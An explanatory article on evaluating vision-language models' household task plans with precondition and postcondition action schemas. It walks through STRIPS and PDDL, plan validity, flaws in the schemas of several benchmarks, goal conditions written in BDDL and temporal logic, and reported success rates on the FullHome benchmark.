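# Evaluating household task plans from vision-language models with precondition and postcondition action schemas

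## Household planning tasks, action schemas and valid plans

Household task planning is the problem of turning a chore, such as putting food away, into a list of actions that a robot can carry out. *MFE-ETP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sets out to evaluate one mainstream design, in which a general-purpose vision-language model picks the actions and separately trained skills move the robot. The model takes in images and text and produces text. To measure at scale how often its plans are right, we need a definition of "right" that a program can apply. Household benchmarks take their definition from automated planning, in which every action comes with an explicit statement of what must be true before it and what becomes true after it.

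### One chore

Preserving food is one of the 100 household tasks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The model receives an image of the room from the robot's viewpoint, showing an apple and a pie on the dinner table and a freezer to put them in. The accompanying text introduces a two-armed humanoid robot, briefly describes the goal and lists fourteen actions, including walking to an object, grasping it, placing it inside something, opening and closing. The model must answer with a sequence of only these actions. It may use an action only when that action's preconditions are met, and it must write out the preconditions and postconditions with each step.

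In a reasonable plan, the robot goes to the freezer, opens it, fetches the apple and the pie one at a time, and closes the door. The general task description gives only the basic chore. The model must use the picture and what it knows about kitchens to work out that the food is an apple and a pie, and that the freezer door has to be open before anything goes in.

### States, predicates and schemas

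A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of named objects, such as on(apple, table). *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for planning from images, uses the standard terms "lifted" for a predicate with an unfilled variable, such as holding(x), and "grounded" for one with specific objects filled in, such as holding(bowl). Only grounded predicates have a truth value. A state is the set of grounded predicates that are true at one moment.

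Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from that set counts as false, which keeps state descriptions short. *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 357 objects per simulated home, so the relation "x is on y" alone has about 127,000 possible instances, nearly all of them false. If a description of a kitchen doesn't list the freezer door as open, the door counts as shut. Camera images can't be read this way, because food that is out of sight behind a closed door may still be there. Merler and colleagues address this in their household tasks by supplying the simulator's record of whatever the robot cannot currently see.

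An action schema consists of an action's name, its parameters, its preconditions and its postconditions. (Planning texts often call the schema an operator and the postconditions effects.) Zhang and colleagues' schema for opening is short: the thing must be closed and within reach, and afterwards it is open. Put the freezer in the blank and the result is an instantiated action, open(freezer). In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, the schema looks like this:

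```
(:action open
   :parameters (?x)
   :precondition (and (reachable ?x) (not (is-open ?x)))
   :effect (is-open ?x))
```

The question mark marks a parameter. The predicate is named is-open because PDDL does not let an action and a predicate share a name. Benchmark papers are less strict, so open(freezer) can mean either the action of opening the freezer or the state of it being open.

The use of preconditions and postconditions to describe actions comes from STRIPS, a problem solver for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) gives the example push(k, m, n), which moves an object k from place m to place n. Its precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. Its "delete list" contains those two facts, and its "add list" puts the robot and the object at n. To compute the next state, a planner removes the facts in the delete list from the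 current state and adds the facts in the add list.

Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain the purpose of the lists in *STRIPS*. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom for each relation that an action left unchanged, such as a box's position when the robot crosses the room. It might then have to prove after every step that the box had not moved. Researchers call this the frame problem. STRIPS avoids it by listing only what an action changes and assuming that everything else stays the same. Checking a plan this way takes little computation, but it leaves out any side effect that the schema's writer forgot.

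PDDL turned this style of description into a shared file format. A committee under Drew McDermott wrote the language for a 1998 planning competition, so that different planners could attempt the same problems. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), keeps the STRIPS rule that facts an action does not mention persist, replaces the delete list with explicit negation, and makes the closed-world assumption the default. A domain definition holds the predicates and action schemas, and a problem definition holds the initial state and the goal. The committee meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out advice about which action to choose when. An evaluator can therefore apply the same rules to a plan from a search algorithm, a person or a vision-language model.

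### What makes a plan valid

Let s be a state and let a be an instantiated action. We denote the action's preconditions by pre(a), the facts it makes true by add(a), and the facts it makes false by del(a).

- The action a is allowed in s if pre(a) holds in s. Every fact that pre(a) requires must be in s, and every fact that it rules out must be absent.
- The next state is s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

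Applying the actions of a plan a₁, …, aₙ in order from an initial state s₀ produces the states s₁, …, sₙ. The plan is executable if each action aᵢ is allowed in the preceding state, sᵢ₋₁. It is successful if it is executable and the goal holds in sₙ. A valid plan, in the planning sense, is a successful one. Ghallab and colleagues define a solution by the same two requirements, for problems whose goal is a condition on the state.

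The chore with only the apple is enough to show how the schemas work. The initial state contains one fact, on(apple, table), so the freezer is shut, the robot's hand is empty and nothing is within reach. The goal is for in(apple, freezer) to be true and is-open(freezer) to be false. The trace below adds some details that Zhang and colleagues' schemas leave unstated. For example, a container must be open before the robot can put anything in it, and walking away from an object puts it out of reach unless the robot is carrying it.

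| Step | Action | Must hold beforehand | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | navigate_to(freezer) | freezer out of reach | nothing | reachable(freezer) |
| 2 | open(freezer) | freezer in reach and shut | nothing | is-open(freezer) |
| 3 | navigate_to(apple) | apple out of reach | reachable(freezer) | reachable(apple) |
| 4 | grasp(apple) | apple in reach, hand empty | on(apple, table) | holding(apple) |
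| 5 | navigate_to(freezer) | freezer out of reach | nothing | reachable(freezer) |
| 6 | place_inside(apple, freezer) | apple in hand, freezer in reach and open | holding(apple) | in(apple, freezer) |
| 7 | close(freezer) | freezer in reach and open | is-open(freezer) | nothing |

Every step is allowed and the goal holds at the end, so the plan is successful. (The last state also contains reachable(apple), although the apple is now behind a shut door. No schema in the trace deletes that fact, so it persists. Here it does no harm.)

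If the plan ends after step 6, it is still executable, but it fails because the door is still open. If step 2 is removed instead, the plan breaks when the robot tries to put the apple into a closed freezer. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models, scores whether a plan can run separately from whether it reaches the goal. The execution success rate is the share of plans that are executable, and the task success rate is the share of tasks whose goal is achieved. If each task gets one plan, the task success rate cannot exceed the execution success rate. A high execution success rate alone is weak evidence that a model plans well, since a plan in which the robot only walks to the freezer is executable.

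The line between the two failures depends partly on how the evaluator writes the schemas. PDDL allows conditional effects, which occur only if some further condition is true when the action starts. In the manual's briefcase example, the action of putting an object into the briefcase is allowed even when the object is somewhere else, but it then has no effect. An evaluator could write place_inside in the same way. Placing an apple in a closed freezer would then be executable but have no effect, whereas it is not executable under the schema in the table. The same model output would therefore get a different execution success rate under each schema.

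### Many correct plans

Most chores have more than one good plan, so similarity to a single reference plan is an unreliable measure of a model's answer. For example, the robot could instead fetch the apple first and open the freezer while holding it, because the schema for opening does not require a free hand. That plan is equally valid and takes six steps instead of seven.

Puig and colleagues measured how much people's plans for the same activity differ. They had crowd workers write programs, meaning sequences of simple actions, for everyday activities. They scored the similarity of two programs as the length of the longest sequence of steps that both share in order, divided by the length of the longer program, so identical programs score 1. The average was 0.40 across 128 programs for watching television, 0.26 for making coffee, 0.08 for folding laundry and 0.04 for cleaning. Some of this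 spread surely comes from people having different chores in mind, since "clean" can mean many things. A reference plan written by a person can also be wrong. When other workers rated a sample of 100 programs, they found 64% complete, 28% missing minor steps and 8% missing crucial ones.

In the apple task, the same measure ranks an invalid plan above a valid one. With the seven-step plan in the table as the reference, the valid plan that fetches the apple first shares five steps in order and scores 5/7, or 0.71. The invalid plan that never opens the freezer shares six and scores 6/7, or 0.86. This happens because the measure gives no extra weight to opening the freezer, the step on which the rest of the plan depends.

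Checking a plan against schemas and a goal accepts any sequence that obeys the rules and ends in a goal state, including one that nobody thought of beforehand. Besides the schemas, someone has to write the initial state and the goal as predicates. Zhang and colleagues have schemas, written as English sentences, but they still had experienced researchers score the plans by hand, 1 for a satisfactory plan and 0 otherwise, reasoning that the correct answer is often not unique.

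### The simulated homes

Most of the household evaluations build on a few simulated environments.

VirtualHome simulates furnished homes in the Unity game engine, where an animated character carries out programs step by step. The character's actions, such as grab, open and switch on, are predefined, and each has preconditions and postconditions, so VirtualHome is close to the planning formalism.

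BEHAVIOR is more a set of activity definitions than a simulator. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li et al., 2021) defines 100 activities, chosen with the help of a survey of how Americans spend their time. Each has an initial condition and a goal condition written in BDDL, a logical language the paper introduces, and any final state that meets the goal condition counts as success. Its successor, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024), has 1,000 activities and a new simulator, OmniGibson.

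iGibson 2.0 is the physics simulator in which the original BEHAVIOR runs. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *iGibson 2.0*, have it track continuous quantities such as temperature and wetness and then translate them into predicates, so that food becomes "cooked" once its temperature has passed a threshold. Robots in it move by continuous motor control, and an evaluator who wants an action like open(freezer) has to add it on top. Merler and colleagues do so by skipping the motion and moving the simulation straight to a state in which the action has taken effect.

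### Planning ahead and planning step by step

Zhang and colleagues test models with open-loop planning, in which the model writes the whole plan in advance. The model does not see the kitchen again, so to write step 6 it must have kept track of where the robot is, what the robot is holding and whether the freezer is open. Because the plan is fixed, a program can check it from start to finish using the rules above.

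In closed-loop planning, the model chooses again after each action and new observation. Merler and colleagues use closed-loop planning even in the variant where the model writes a complete plan each time. The robot carries out only the first action, and the model then plans again from a new image. In their household tasks, the simulator picks object positions partly at random, so actions occasionally fail. Unlike an open-loop planner, a closed-loop planner can notice the failure and try again.

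Scores are hard to compare when one system can revise its plan during a task and the other cannot. Merler and colleagues raise this problem about an earlier study of a system called DKPrompt. That study compared two ways of using a vision-language model. As a direct planner, the model chooses the actions itself. As a predicate reader, it only reports which predicates are true in an image, and a symbolic planner chooses the actions. The predicate reader scored much higher on five household tasks. But its planner could revise the plan whenever a condition turned out to be false, while the direct planner had to commit to a full plan at the start, so some of the gap may have come from replanning.

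## Writing the preconditions and postconditions

Whether a model plans ahead or step by step, the evaluation of its actions depends on schemas that a person has to write. Zhang and colleagues' list of actions shows what can go wrong. They wrote it in English for a model to read and people to apply, so its gaps never caused a program to fail.

### An action table in English

The fourteen actions are navigate_to, grasp, open, close, slice, wipe, wait, toggle, water and five ways of placing one object relative to another (on top, under, inside, to the left, to the right). Seven of them, in paraphrase:

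| Action | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| navigate_to(x) | x is out of reach | x is within reach |
| grasp(x) | x is within reach; the robot holds nothing | the robot holds x and has not moved |
| place_inside(x, y) | the robot holds x; y is within reach | x is inside y; the robot has not moved; y is within reach |
| open(x) | x is closed and within reach | x is open |
| wipe(x, y) | the robot holds x; y is within reach | the robot still holds x; the state of y is unchanged |
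| slice(x) | x is unsliced and within reach | x is sliced |
| toggle(x) | x is open or closed, and within reach | x is closed or open |

A person reading a plan fills in missing details without noticing, but a program that applies the table literally under the STRIPS rule leaves unchanged anything an action does not mention.

The preconditions for placing something inside a container do not require the container to be open, so the robot can walk to the apple, grasp it, walk to the freezer and put the apple in through the shut door. These four steps achieve the goal of the apple chore, which is to have the apple inside and the door closed.

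The schema for slicing doesn't require a knife or restrict what can be sliced. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes a list of nine object properties, among them sliceable, slicing tool, cleaning tool, openable and grabbable, which they use to test whether models know what objects are for. But no schema refers to these properties. A program could therefore have the robot slice the table, wipe a window with a pie, or open an apple, which counts as closed because it isn't listed as open.

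The postcondition for wiping is that the state of the wiped object is unchanged. Taken literally, this means a stained table is still stained after wiping, and the robot has no action that removes dirt, even though surface cleaning is one of the benchmark's twenty task types. The postcondition may only mean that the table stays where it is.

Toggling means pressing a button to turn something on or off, but its conditions describe a door being open or closed. Part of the precondition is that the object is open or closed, which is always true. The postcondition is "closed or open", so a program can't use it to compute the next state. A microwave has both a door and a power switch, so it needs a separate predicate for each.

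Grasping requires that the robot hold nothing, although the prompt describes a robot with two arms. This simplification is defensible and only adds an extra trip for the pie. The bigger problem is that no placing action has the postcondition that the robot no longer holds the object. If the schemas are read literally, the robot can never grasp a second object, so it cannot store both the apple and the pie.

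Finally, walking to one object does not put any other object out of reach. A robot that has visited the freezer and then gone to the table could drop the apple into the freezer from across the room, but it could not walk back, because navigate_to(freezer) is allowed only when the freezer is out of reach. The sensible seven-step plan for the apple fails at step 5 for this reason.

Applied literally, the table accepts a plan that goes through a shut door and rejects one that opens it. This affects Zhang and colleagues' scores less, because people judged the plans. But the models received the same table, with an instruction to use an action only when its preconditions hold, so a model that follows the table exactly can score lower than one that ignores it and relies on common sense.

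### What an action leaves unchanged

The faults in walking and placing both leave a fact true when it should have become false. They result from how STRIPS handles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). STRIPS assumes that any fact an action's schema doesn't mention stays the same, so the writer has to think of every change, including changes that have little to do with the action's purpose.

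Zhang and colleagues' table is inconsistent about whether postconditions list facts that an action leaves unchanged. The postconditions for grasping and placing state that the robot has not moved, and those for wiping state that it still holds the cloth. If unlisted facts are assumed not to change, these entries are redundant. Otherwise, opening and closing need the same kind of entries, and they have none. Although a person can work with this ambiguity, a program needs one rule for how to treat unlisted facts.

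Indirect changes are the easiest to forget. In the briefcase example of Ghallab and colleagues, the schema for moving the briefcase has an extra clause under which every object inside is now at the new place and no longer at the old one. Without this clause, the papers would still be recorded as at home after the briefcase had moved to the office.

Closing a freezer has an indirect effect too, because it cuts the robot off from the food. Merler and colleagues include this in their household schemas, which they wrote in PDDL. Their schema for closing, with comments added here, is:

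```
(:action close-container
   :parameters (?c - container)     ; works on any container
   :precondition (and
      (reachable ?c)                ; the robot is near enough
      (open ?c))                    ; there is something to close
   :effect (and
      (not (open ?c))               ; the intended change
      (forall (?o - object)         ; then go through all objects:
         (when (inside ?o ?c)       ; those shut in by the door
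            (not (reachable ?o)))))) ; can no longer be touched
```

This removes the leftover fact from the apple trace, where the apple stayed "reachable" behind a closed door.

Even careful PDDL can leave outdated facts in the state. When the robot in Merler and colleagues' domain grasps an object m, the schema deletes every fact of the form nextto(m, y) but no fact of the form nextto(y, m). Suppose a bowl is beside a plate and the state contains the relation in both directions. After the robot carries the bowl away, the state still lists the plate as next to the bowl. A writer can prevent this by deleting both directions or by storing the relation only once.

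### Which conditions to leave out

The shut door and the missing knife are gaps in the preconditions, which no default fills. Putting an apple in a real freezer requires an open door, room on the shelf, a drawer that isn't frozen in place, an apple that isn't stuck to the robot's fingers, and so on without end. This is the qualification problem, which McCarthy describes in *Circumscription* (1980). The practical answer is to write down the conditions that matter for the tasks at hand and assume the others hold.

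The problem is much smaller in a simulated home, because a condition can matter only if the simulator represents it. Li and colleagues' version of BEHAVIOR has fifteen object states and relations, such as dusty, frozen and inside, so a writer can consider all fifteen for each action. Opening a drawer, for example, needs no precondition that the drawer isn't frozen in place, because that never happens in this simulator.

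The writer still has to decide how much of the real activity to include in the schema. In Li and colleagues' schemas, cooking requires that the food be on or in a pan, but not that a stove be on. Drying something requires that it be soaked, but doesn't require a towel. These omissions do little harm in a benchmark about the order of steps, but would be serious in one about kitchen knowledge or fire safety. A reasonable rule is to include a condition if people who rely on the score would object to a plan that ignores it.

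Adding conditions freely is risky because each one can also rule out plans that would work. Merler and colleagues allow the robot to open a container only with an empty hand. That suits a one-armed robot and a heavy door, but it also rules out opening a fridge with an elbow, as many people do.

### Schemas that a program runs

Li and colleagues' set is the largest of the three. It has 33 action schemas with 99 preconditions and 57 effects for VirtualHome, and 30 schemas with 84 preconditions and 51 effects for BEHAVIOR. On average, an action in either has about three preconditions and fewer than two effects. Merler and colleagues use only seven actions and six predicates for their household tasks. The predicates are reachable, holding, open, ontop, nextto and inside.

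VirtualHome came without a PDDL file, so Li and colleagues defined the predicates themselves and wrote each schema to match the simulator's code. For BEHAVIOR, they adapted an existing PDDL file, adding predicates and changing some preconditions and effects. Because BEHAVIOR had no layer of high-level actions to run, they also built a symbolic simulator that keeps the state as a graph of objects and relations. Such decisions affect later evaluations for years. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still evaluates two language models on VirtualHome with the Embodied Agent Interface framework.

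The same action looks different in each benchmark:

| | MFE-ETP | Embodied Agent Interface (BEHAVIOR) | ViPlan (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | place_inside(x, y) | RIGHT_PLACE_INSIDE(y) | place-inside(x, y) |
| Must hold beforehand | the robot holds x; y is within reach | the right hand holds something; y is accessible, big enough and, if it can open, open | the robot holds x; y is within reach and open |
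| Becomes true | x is inside y | the object from the right hand is inside y | x is inside y |
| Becomes false | nothing listed | nothing listed | the robot holds x |

Li and colleagues' condition "open if openable" covers containers without lids, such as baskets and bowls. ViPlan requires every container to be open, so someone has to record a basket as open in the initial state. But of the three schemas, only ViPlan's explicitly empties the hand. Li and colleagues omit this effect from their written description, though their code must include it, since their longer plans go on to pick up more objects.

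Such differences also occur within a single benchmark. In one place, Li and colleagues write that to soak a rag, the robot must hold it next to a running sink. Their table of simulator actions instead requires the rag to be in the running sink or in a pot, and one of the robot's hands to be empty. A robot standing at the running sink with the rag in its hand can soak it according to the first description but not according to the table.

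### Design choices and their costs

**Coarse or fine actions.** Li and colleagues count from 50 to more than 1,000 low-level actions in a BEHAVIOR task. Their own plans for these tasks average 14.6 steps, because a single action such as CLEAN stands for many low-level ones. Merging actions this way removes chances for the model to make mistakes and for the evaluator to see them. Some of VirtualHome's actions are finer, such as standing up, turning to face something and plugging in an appliance. Li and colleagues report that models' plans sometimes omit having a seated character stand up before it does anything else. If the walking action included standing up, the same plans would get past that step.

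The evaluator's observations limit how finely a task can be divided into actions. For their block-stacking tasks, Merler and colleagues replaced the standard set of actions with a single one that moves a block to a column, because their images do not show the robot and so cannot show whether it is holding a block.

**Explicit or automatic navigation.** In Li and colleagues' BEHAVIOR simulator, the robot automatically walks to an object whenever an action requires it. This shortens the seven-step apple plan to four steps: open the freezer, grasp the apple, place it inside, and close the freezer. However, the benchmark no longer tests whether a model keeps track of where the robot is. This omission matters because Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4V often left out necessary walks or added needless ones.

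Explicit navigation requires a rule for which objects are within reach, and a simple rule can make sensible plans illegal. In ViPlan, walking to an object puts everything else out of reach, except the contents of an open container that the robot has walked to. A table is not a container, so the robot cannot walk to the table and pick up an apple from it. It has to walk to the apple instead. The prompt includes this rule, so it is fair to test whether the model follows it, but a failure is weak evidence that the model misunderstands how kitchens work.

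Keeping track of what a robot is holding is easy when it has one hand. Li and colleagues model two, and 18 of their 30 BEHAVIOR actions are nine actions written once for each hand. This duplication makes it easy to introduce errors. In the written table, RIGHT_GRASP requires an empty right hand, but LEFT_GRASP requires only that one of the two hands be empty. Read literally, the table lets the robot pick up a cup with a left hand that is already full. A single grasp action with the hand as a parameter would avoid the problem.

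Whether a sensible plan is legal can depend on how many hands the robot has. Suppose the robot fetches the apple first and opens the freezer while holding it. Zhang and colleagues' schema for opening allows this. Li and colleagues' schema requires one free hand, so it allows this for a two-handed robot. Merler and colleagues' schema forbids it.

**Redundant actions.** All three sets forbid opening something that is already open, and Ghallab and colleagues' briefcase cannot move to where it already is. Such conditions help detect errors in a model's state tracking, but they also make an otherwise good plan non-executable if it contains a single harmless extra step. An evaluator who cares mainly about results could let the redundant action go ahead without effect.

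When an action's preconditions fail, Li and colleagues' simulator stops and the evaluator judges the state reached so far. This suits plans written in advance, but it is harsh because a plan with one early mistake can stop at the same step as a plan that is wrong throughout. The steps after the failure also go untested.

Merler and colleagues reject an illegal action, leave the state unchanged and tell the model that the action failed, so that it can try something else. The score therefore partly measures recovery and depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Some models in their tests used the extra attempts poorly, repeating a rejected action or alternating between two of them until the episode ended. It makes sense to report the number of rejected actions next to the success rate, because a model that succeeds after twenty illegal attempts is a worse planner than one that succeeds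 without any.

### Testing a schema set

Most of the faults above are easy to find if someone looks for them. The first checks below need only the schemas, and the later ones need whole tasks.

1. **Draw up a grid of predicates and actions.** Mark where each action requires, adds or deletes each predicate. If a goal includes a change that no action can bring about, such as removing a stain, the task is impossible. A predicate that actions add but never delete is suspicious. In Zhang and colleagues' table, "the robot holds x" and "x is within reach" are both of this kind.

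2. **Break one precondition at a time.** For each action, set up a state in which everything is in order except one condition, and confirm that the program refuses the action. Then try it on absurd objects, for example by slicing the table. This only tests conditions that someone has written down or can think of, so it helps if a second person chooses the absurd cases.

3. **Inspect the entire next state.** Run each action once in a small scene and read every fact that results. Someone who checks only that the freezer is now open will miss a fact that should have disappeared.

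4. **Run long random sequences of legal actions.** After each step, have a program look for combinations that can't occur, such as an apple that is both in the robot's hand and in the freezer, or one hand holding two things.

5. **Have an oracle planner solve every task.** This is a symbolic planner that receives the complete, correct state from the simulator, so it makes no perception errors. Merler and colleagues used one to verify that each household task was solvable, since their simulator places objects partly at random. With the literal MFE-ETP table, the planner would find no way to store both the apple and the pie.

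6. **Read the oracle's plans.** Solvability exposes schemas that are too strict, but a missing precondition only makes tasks easier to solve. If the planner returns the shortest plan, it will tend to find such shortcuts. For the apple alone it would return the four steps through the shut freezer door, and anyone who reads them will see what is wrong.

7. **Replay plans that people wrote or acted out.** Li and colleagues derived their BEHAVIOR plans from recordings of people doing the chores in virtual reality, then ran the plans in the simulator to confirm that they were executable and reached the goal. When the schemas reject a human plan, either a precondition is too strict or an earlier action lacks an effect. The plan can also be at fault: human raters gave Li and colleagues' annotated actions an average of 3.73 out of 5 for accuracy.

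8. **Compare every copy of the schemas.** A benchmark may have an English version for the model, a PDDL version for the planner and program code for the simulator. Running the same plans through the PDDL and the code will reveal disagreements like the one about soaking. Someone has to compare the English line by line, because it is the only version the model sees.

After any correction to a schema, the oracle planner has to solve all the tasks again, because the change may have made some of them impossible. For instance, if slicing now requires a knife, making a salad becomes impossible in any kitchen without one.

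## Setting the goal and choosing what the model is told

To test schemas with an oracle planner, someone also has to write a goal for every task. The evaluator then decides how much of the goal and the scene to show the model. If the model receives a casual request instead of the finished goal, it has to work out what the person wants as well as plan.

### From a chore to a goal condition

For BDDL, the language of BEHAVIOR's goals, Srivastava and colleagues borrowed PDDL's syntax for states but left out actions. In Embodied Agent Interface, Li and colleagues give this example of a goal, slightly simplified:

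```
(:goal
   (forpairs
      (?apple - apple)
      (?jar - jar)
      (inside ?apple ?jar)))
```

The word "forpairs" is a quantifier, an operator that applies a condition across objects of a kind. It asks for a one-to-one matching of apples to jars that includes every apple or every jar. With two apples and two jars, the goal expands into two concrete alternatives:

- inside(apple1, jar1) and inside(apple2, jar2)
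- inside(apple2, jar1) and inside(apple1, jar2)

Two apples in one jar do not satisfy it. With three apples and two jars, one apple can stay on the table, because the matching already includes every jar. An evaluator who wants every apple put away, and doesn't mind apples sharing a jar, should instead write that for every apple there is a jar that contains it. With two apples and two jars, that goal has four alternatives.

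Li and colleagues count an average of 6.7 concrete conditions and 4,164.4 alternatives per BEHAVIOR task. A few tasks may account for most of the alternatives. The gift-basket task in BEHAVIOR has four candles, which can be matched to four baskets in 24 ways. If each basket also needs one of each of three other gifts, the goal has 24⁴, or 331,776, alternatives. One such task among the 100 would add about 3,300 to the average.

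A program can check the final state against the quantified goal, so nobody has to list the alternatives to decide whether a plan succeeded. Listing them helps when giving partial credit or scoring a goal that the model wrote itself.

A goal condition is precise, but it records one person's idea of the chore. In Zhang and colleagues' version of preserving food, an apple and a pie go into a freezer. In the BEHAVIOR version that Li and colleagues use, the robot slices and cooks strawberries, seals them in a jar and freezes some beef. Srivastava and colleagues expected such variation and collected two definitions of each activity from American freelancers. The freelancers assembled the conditions from visual blocks and did not need to know any logic. The researchers' software confirmed that each definition was feasible in at least three simulated homes, but this check did not test whether other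 people would recognise the chore.

Some goals are too specific. The goal for cleaning sneakers requires the shoes to be on the floor, and Li and colleagues report that every model left this condition out when translating the instruction into a goal. They treat the omission as a weakness of the models, but the condition could equally be arbitrary, since few people care where the clean shoes end up. Copying goals from recorded final states makes the problem worse, because a recording of someone turning on a light may end with that person on a chair. Li and colleagues therefore wrote their VirtualHome goals by hand, and for this task kept only the condition that the light is on.

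Yes-or-no predicates also need a cut-off. In the original BEHAVIOR, opening a window a crack could turn it from "not open" to "open" and complete the activity. In BEHAVIOR-1K, Li and colleagues introduced three-valued predicates for such properties, with a middle range between the two extremes.

### Goals that a final state cannot express

About ten VirtualHome actions imitate body movements and change nothing in the environment. Li and colleagues handle these with action goals, which require the plan to contain a particular action. For example, a plan for petting a cat must contain touch(cat). Of their 801 VirtualHome goals, 162 are action goals.

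Xu and colleagues tell the model to name an action in the goal only if states and relations cannot fully capture the task. Their examples are WATCH for watching television and WASH for washing clothes. The WASH example is debatable because clean clothes are a lasting result that could be represented as a state.

An evaluator can also avoid action goals by adding a predicate to record that an action happened. If the schema for touching has the postcondition petted(cat), and no action deletes it, the evaluator can tell from the final state that the cat was petted.

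The final state can also fail to show the order of events. If the robot puts a cup on a dirty table and then wipes around it, the result is a clean table with a cup on it, just as if the robot had wiped first. A requirement to wipe first is a process constraint, a condition on the order of events or on intermediate states.

Li and colleagues write action goals and ordering requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes it as widely used for agents' instructions, goals and safety constraints. Embodied Agent Interface uses a fragment of LTL with "and", "or", "not", "implies", quantifiers and one temporal connective, "then". Let T be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a plan produces.

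- A formula without "then" holds on T if it is true at some moment in T.
- "φ₁ then φ₂" holds on T if we can cut T in two so that φ₁ holds on the first part and φ₂ holds on the second.

One of Li and colleagues' examples describes the stages of browsing the internet:

```
ontop(character, chair)
then holds_rh(character, mouse) and holds_lh(character, keyboard)
then facing(character, computer)
```

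The character sits down, then has the mouse in the right hand and the keyboard in the left, then faces the computer.

Under the first rule alone, a plan would pass even if the robot put the apple in the freezer and then took it out again. Li and colleagues avoid this by checking state goals against the final state when they score a plan.

The second rule is weaker than the English word suggests. Take "clean(table) then on(cup, table)" and a robot that does things in the wrong order:

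| Step | Action | clean(table) | on(cup, table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | put the cup on the table | false | true |
| 2 | wipe the table | true | true |
| 3 | walk away | true | true |

If we cut after step 2, the table is clean in the first part and the cup is on the table in the second, so the formula holds. The problem is that facts like on(cup, table) persist, and the formula allows them to be true early.

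The standard operator "until" solves this, and *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023) includes it in its LTL grammar. "Not on(cup, table) until clean(table)" requires the cup to stay off the table until the table is clean. Li and colleagues have not implemented "until", because they consider "then" sufficient for their tasks. They have also not implemented "globally", which requires a condition to hold at every moment, as many safety rules do. An evaluator who uses their LTL fragment for stricter ordering rules should first test it on a few plans with the steps reversed.

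### What the evaluator reveals

Once the goal is set, the evaluator can show the model all of it, part of it, or only a request in everyday language. The evaluator also chooses how much to tell the model about the scene. The more information the evaluator supplies, the fewer abilities the test measures.

| The evaluator supplies | The model no longer has to |
|---|---|
| a text description instead of an image | recognise objects and see what state they are in |
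| a label or ID number for each object | work out which object a name refers to |
| only the relevant objects | find them among everything else in the home |
| the goal as explicit conditions | interpret the request, including what it leaves unsaid |
| facts the robot cannot currently see | search, remember or allow for not knowing |
| object properties, such as having a switch | know what each object can do |

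These disclosures overlap, since an explicit goal such as on(cup, table) also reveals two of the relevant objects, although not the rag for wiping the table. A list of relevant objects can also reveal part of the answer. For their action-planning test, Li and colleagues choose which initial facts to show based on what differs between the initial and final states, so the model gets a hint about which things a correct plan will change.

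Giving the model hidden facts can be reasonable. Merler and colleagues do so because their household tasks are not about searching cupboards. A robot in a known home might also have a reliable inventory of it. But a score obtained with an explicit goal and a short object list is poor evidence of how well a robot would plan with only a camera and a spoken request.

The cleanest way to measure how a piece of information affects a model's performance is to run the same tasks with and without it. Li and colleagues come close to doing this for goals on the BEHAVIOR benchmark. GPT-4o succeeded on 48.0% of tasks when it received the correct goal and broke it into intermediate states. The rate dropped to 38.0% when it first had to write the goal itself from the instruction. The benchmark's instructions are fairly explicit, often naming the objects and where they should go, so vaguer requests would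 probably lower the rate further.

### FullHome: a full scene and an everyday request

*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FullHome, a benchmark in which the model has to work out the goal and the relevant objects. Of its 400 tasks, 300 are in VirtualHome and 100 are in BEHAVIOR. In 265 "goal tasks", only the final state counts. The other 135 are "process tasks", which also have ordering constraints.

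The model receives a text description of the entire home and a text request, and must return a list of actions. The description states that a cup is dirty or that a lamp has a switch, so FullHome does not test whether a model can see these things. A VirtualHome scene takes about 84,300 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

In one task, the user has a few minutes for lunch, plans to make a sandwich at the kitchen counter and "sip some water at the dining table", and asks the robot to get the area ready. The hidden goal is for the counter, the table and a particular cup to be clean. GPT-4o wiped the surfaces but did not wash the cup, so it failed. GPT-5 cleaned all three. A person could also take the request to mean laying out the food, which the goal doesn't include.

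Li, Feng and colleagues tried to limit such ambiguity. They started with 840 candidate tasks, ran a reference solution for each, had people review the tasks that passed, and kept 400. For process tasks, they also checked that the constraints ruled out at least one plan that reached the same final state. Only a third of the VirtualHome process candidates remained, compared with two-thirds of the goal candidates.

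The table gives success rates in percent. The first number in each cell is for direct prompting, where the model reads the full scene and writes the actions. The second is for TaskGround, the paper's proposed method.

| Model | VirtualHome, goal | VirtualHome, process | BEHAVIOR, goal | BEHAVIOR, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.5 → 73.5 | 26.0 → 46.0 | 46.2 → 64.6 | 31.4 → 51.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 → 57.0 | 4.0 → 34.0 | 32.3 → 64.6 | 17.1 → 45.7 |
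| GPT-4o | 8.0 → 49.0 | 5.0 → 37.0 | 32.3 → 52.3 | 23.3 → 35.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.5 → 48.5 | 2.0 → 19.0 | 9.2 → 38.5 | 5.7 → 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5 → 63.0 | 15.0 → 36.0 | 27.7 → 47.7 | 25.7 → 42.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 5.0 → 43.5 | 1.0 → 23.0 | 10.8 → 43.1 | 11.4 → 40.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 → 37.0 | 1.0 → 19.0 | 0.0 → 29.2 | 5.7 → 34.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 → 47.5 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 1.5 → 43.1 | 14.3 → 40.0 |

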